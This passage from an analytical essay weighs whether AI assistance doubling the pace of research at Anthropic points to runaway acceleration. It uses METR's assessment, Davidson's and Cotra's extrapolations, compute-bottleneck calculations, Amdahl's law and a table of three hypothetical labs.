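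Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers more and the researchers producing better models sooner. The extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year, much earlier than most outside researchers had projected.

The extrapolation assumes that each improvement in the models keeps making researchers faster, and that this outweighs both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and any shortage of chips. The result depends heavily on this assumption. In a hypothetical example, a lab now moves at twice its old pace and needs two more years' worth of old progress to double its pace again, which takes one year. If every later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the pace becomes infinite after two years. If every doubling needs twice as much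 progress as the last, each one takes a year, so the pace keeps doubling every year but never becomes infinite.

One year of data on one company is weak evidence about which of these patterns will follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Some of the recent gain may have come from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would slow at a lab that stopped adding training compute.

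### Why a doubling fits three accounts of the bottleneck

Davidson argues that if extra labour doubled the pace of progress, that would rule out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because growth in compute has not accelerated. This can be checked using Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute. With compute on its old trend, even unlimited labour could raise overall progress to only 1.81 times its old pace, so AI could not have doubled the pace by itself. It could have produced 80% of METR's main estimate, but only with a researcher uplift of about 18.

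This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an uplift of about 2.4 is enough at the same elasticity if the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it. The ceiling of 1.81 also does not apply if Anthropic gave researchers more chips than the old trend would have provided. Davidson's statement that compute growth has not accelerated is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, but METR's public conclusions do not establish whether the same is true of experiment compute.

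Even if the doubling were real, several things could limit Anthropic next. The table compares three invented labs that each start with ten useful experiments a week. AI doubles the number of experiments each lab can code, and later doubles it again.

| Lab | Experiments now | After AI doubles coding again |
|---|---|---|
| Started with enough chips for 20 experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Started with enough chips for 10, then bought as many again | 20 | 40 if it doubles its chips again, 20 if not |
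| Started with enough chips for 10, but AI halves the chips each experiment needs every time it doubles coding | 20 | 40 with the same chips |

Chips had not limited the first lab until now. Its output has doubled, and someone looking only at the past year would see no bottleneck, but the lab has just used its last spare chips. The second lab was short of chips from the beginning and bought more, which it can keep doing as long as it has money and chips are available. In the third lab, AI relieves the chip shortage as fast as it creates one, so neither coding nor chips limits the lab.

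Under Amdahl's law, work that has doubled in speed may have little or much room left to speed up. If AI speeds up 60% of the work sixfold, the whole becomes twice as fast and can never exceed 2.5 times its original speed. Speeding up 90% of the work 2.25-fold also doubles the overall speed, but the limit is then 10 times the original.

Anthropic probably has something in common with all three labs. Its researchers used to skip experiments because the code took too long to write, which suggests that coding limited them more than chips did and that some of the gain came from using spare capacity in other stages. They now name compute as a limit. METR expects that experiment compute will not run short, which makes sense if Anthropic keeps buying chips. AI also seems to get more out of each chip. In *TasteVal*, the best model matched an expert's result with less than half the chip time, though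 only in small experiments.

More data on compute would help distinguish these accounts. In September, Anthropic published its first snapshot of how it divides its compute. A series of such figures, together with total compute, would show whether its supply of research chips has grown faster than before. If it has not and the models still improve twice as fast, Tadepalli's objection is much weaker. If the pace stops rising in 2027 despite better AI, a shortage of chips is one possible explanation. Another is that the benchmarks are saturated and may no longer measure the improvement.
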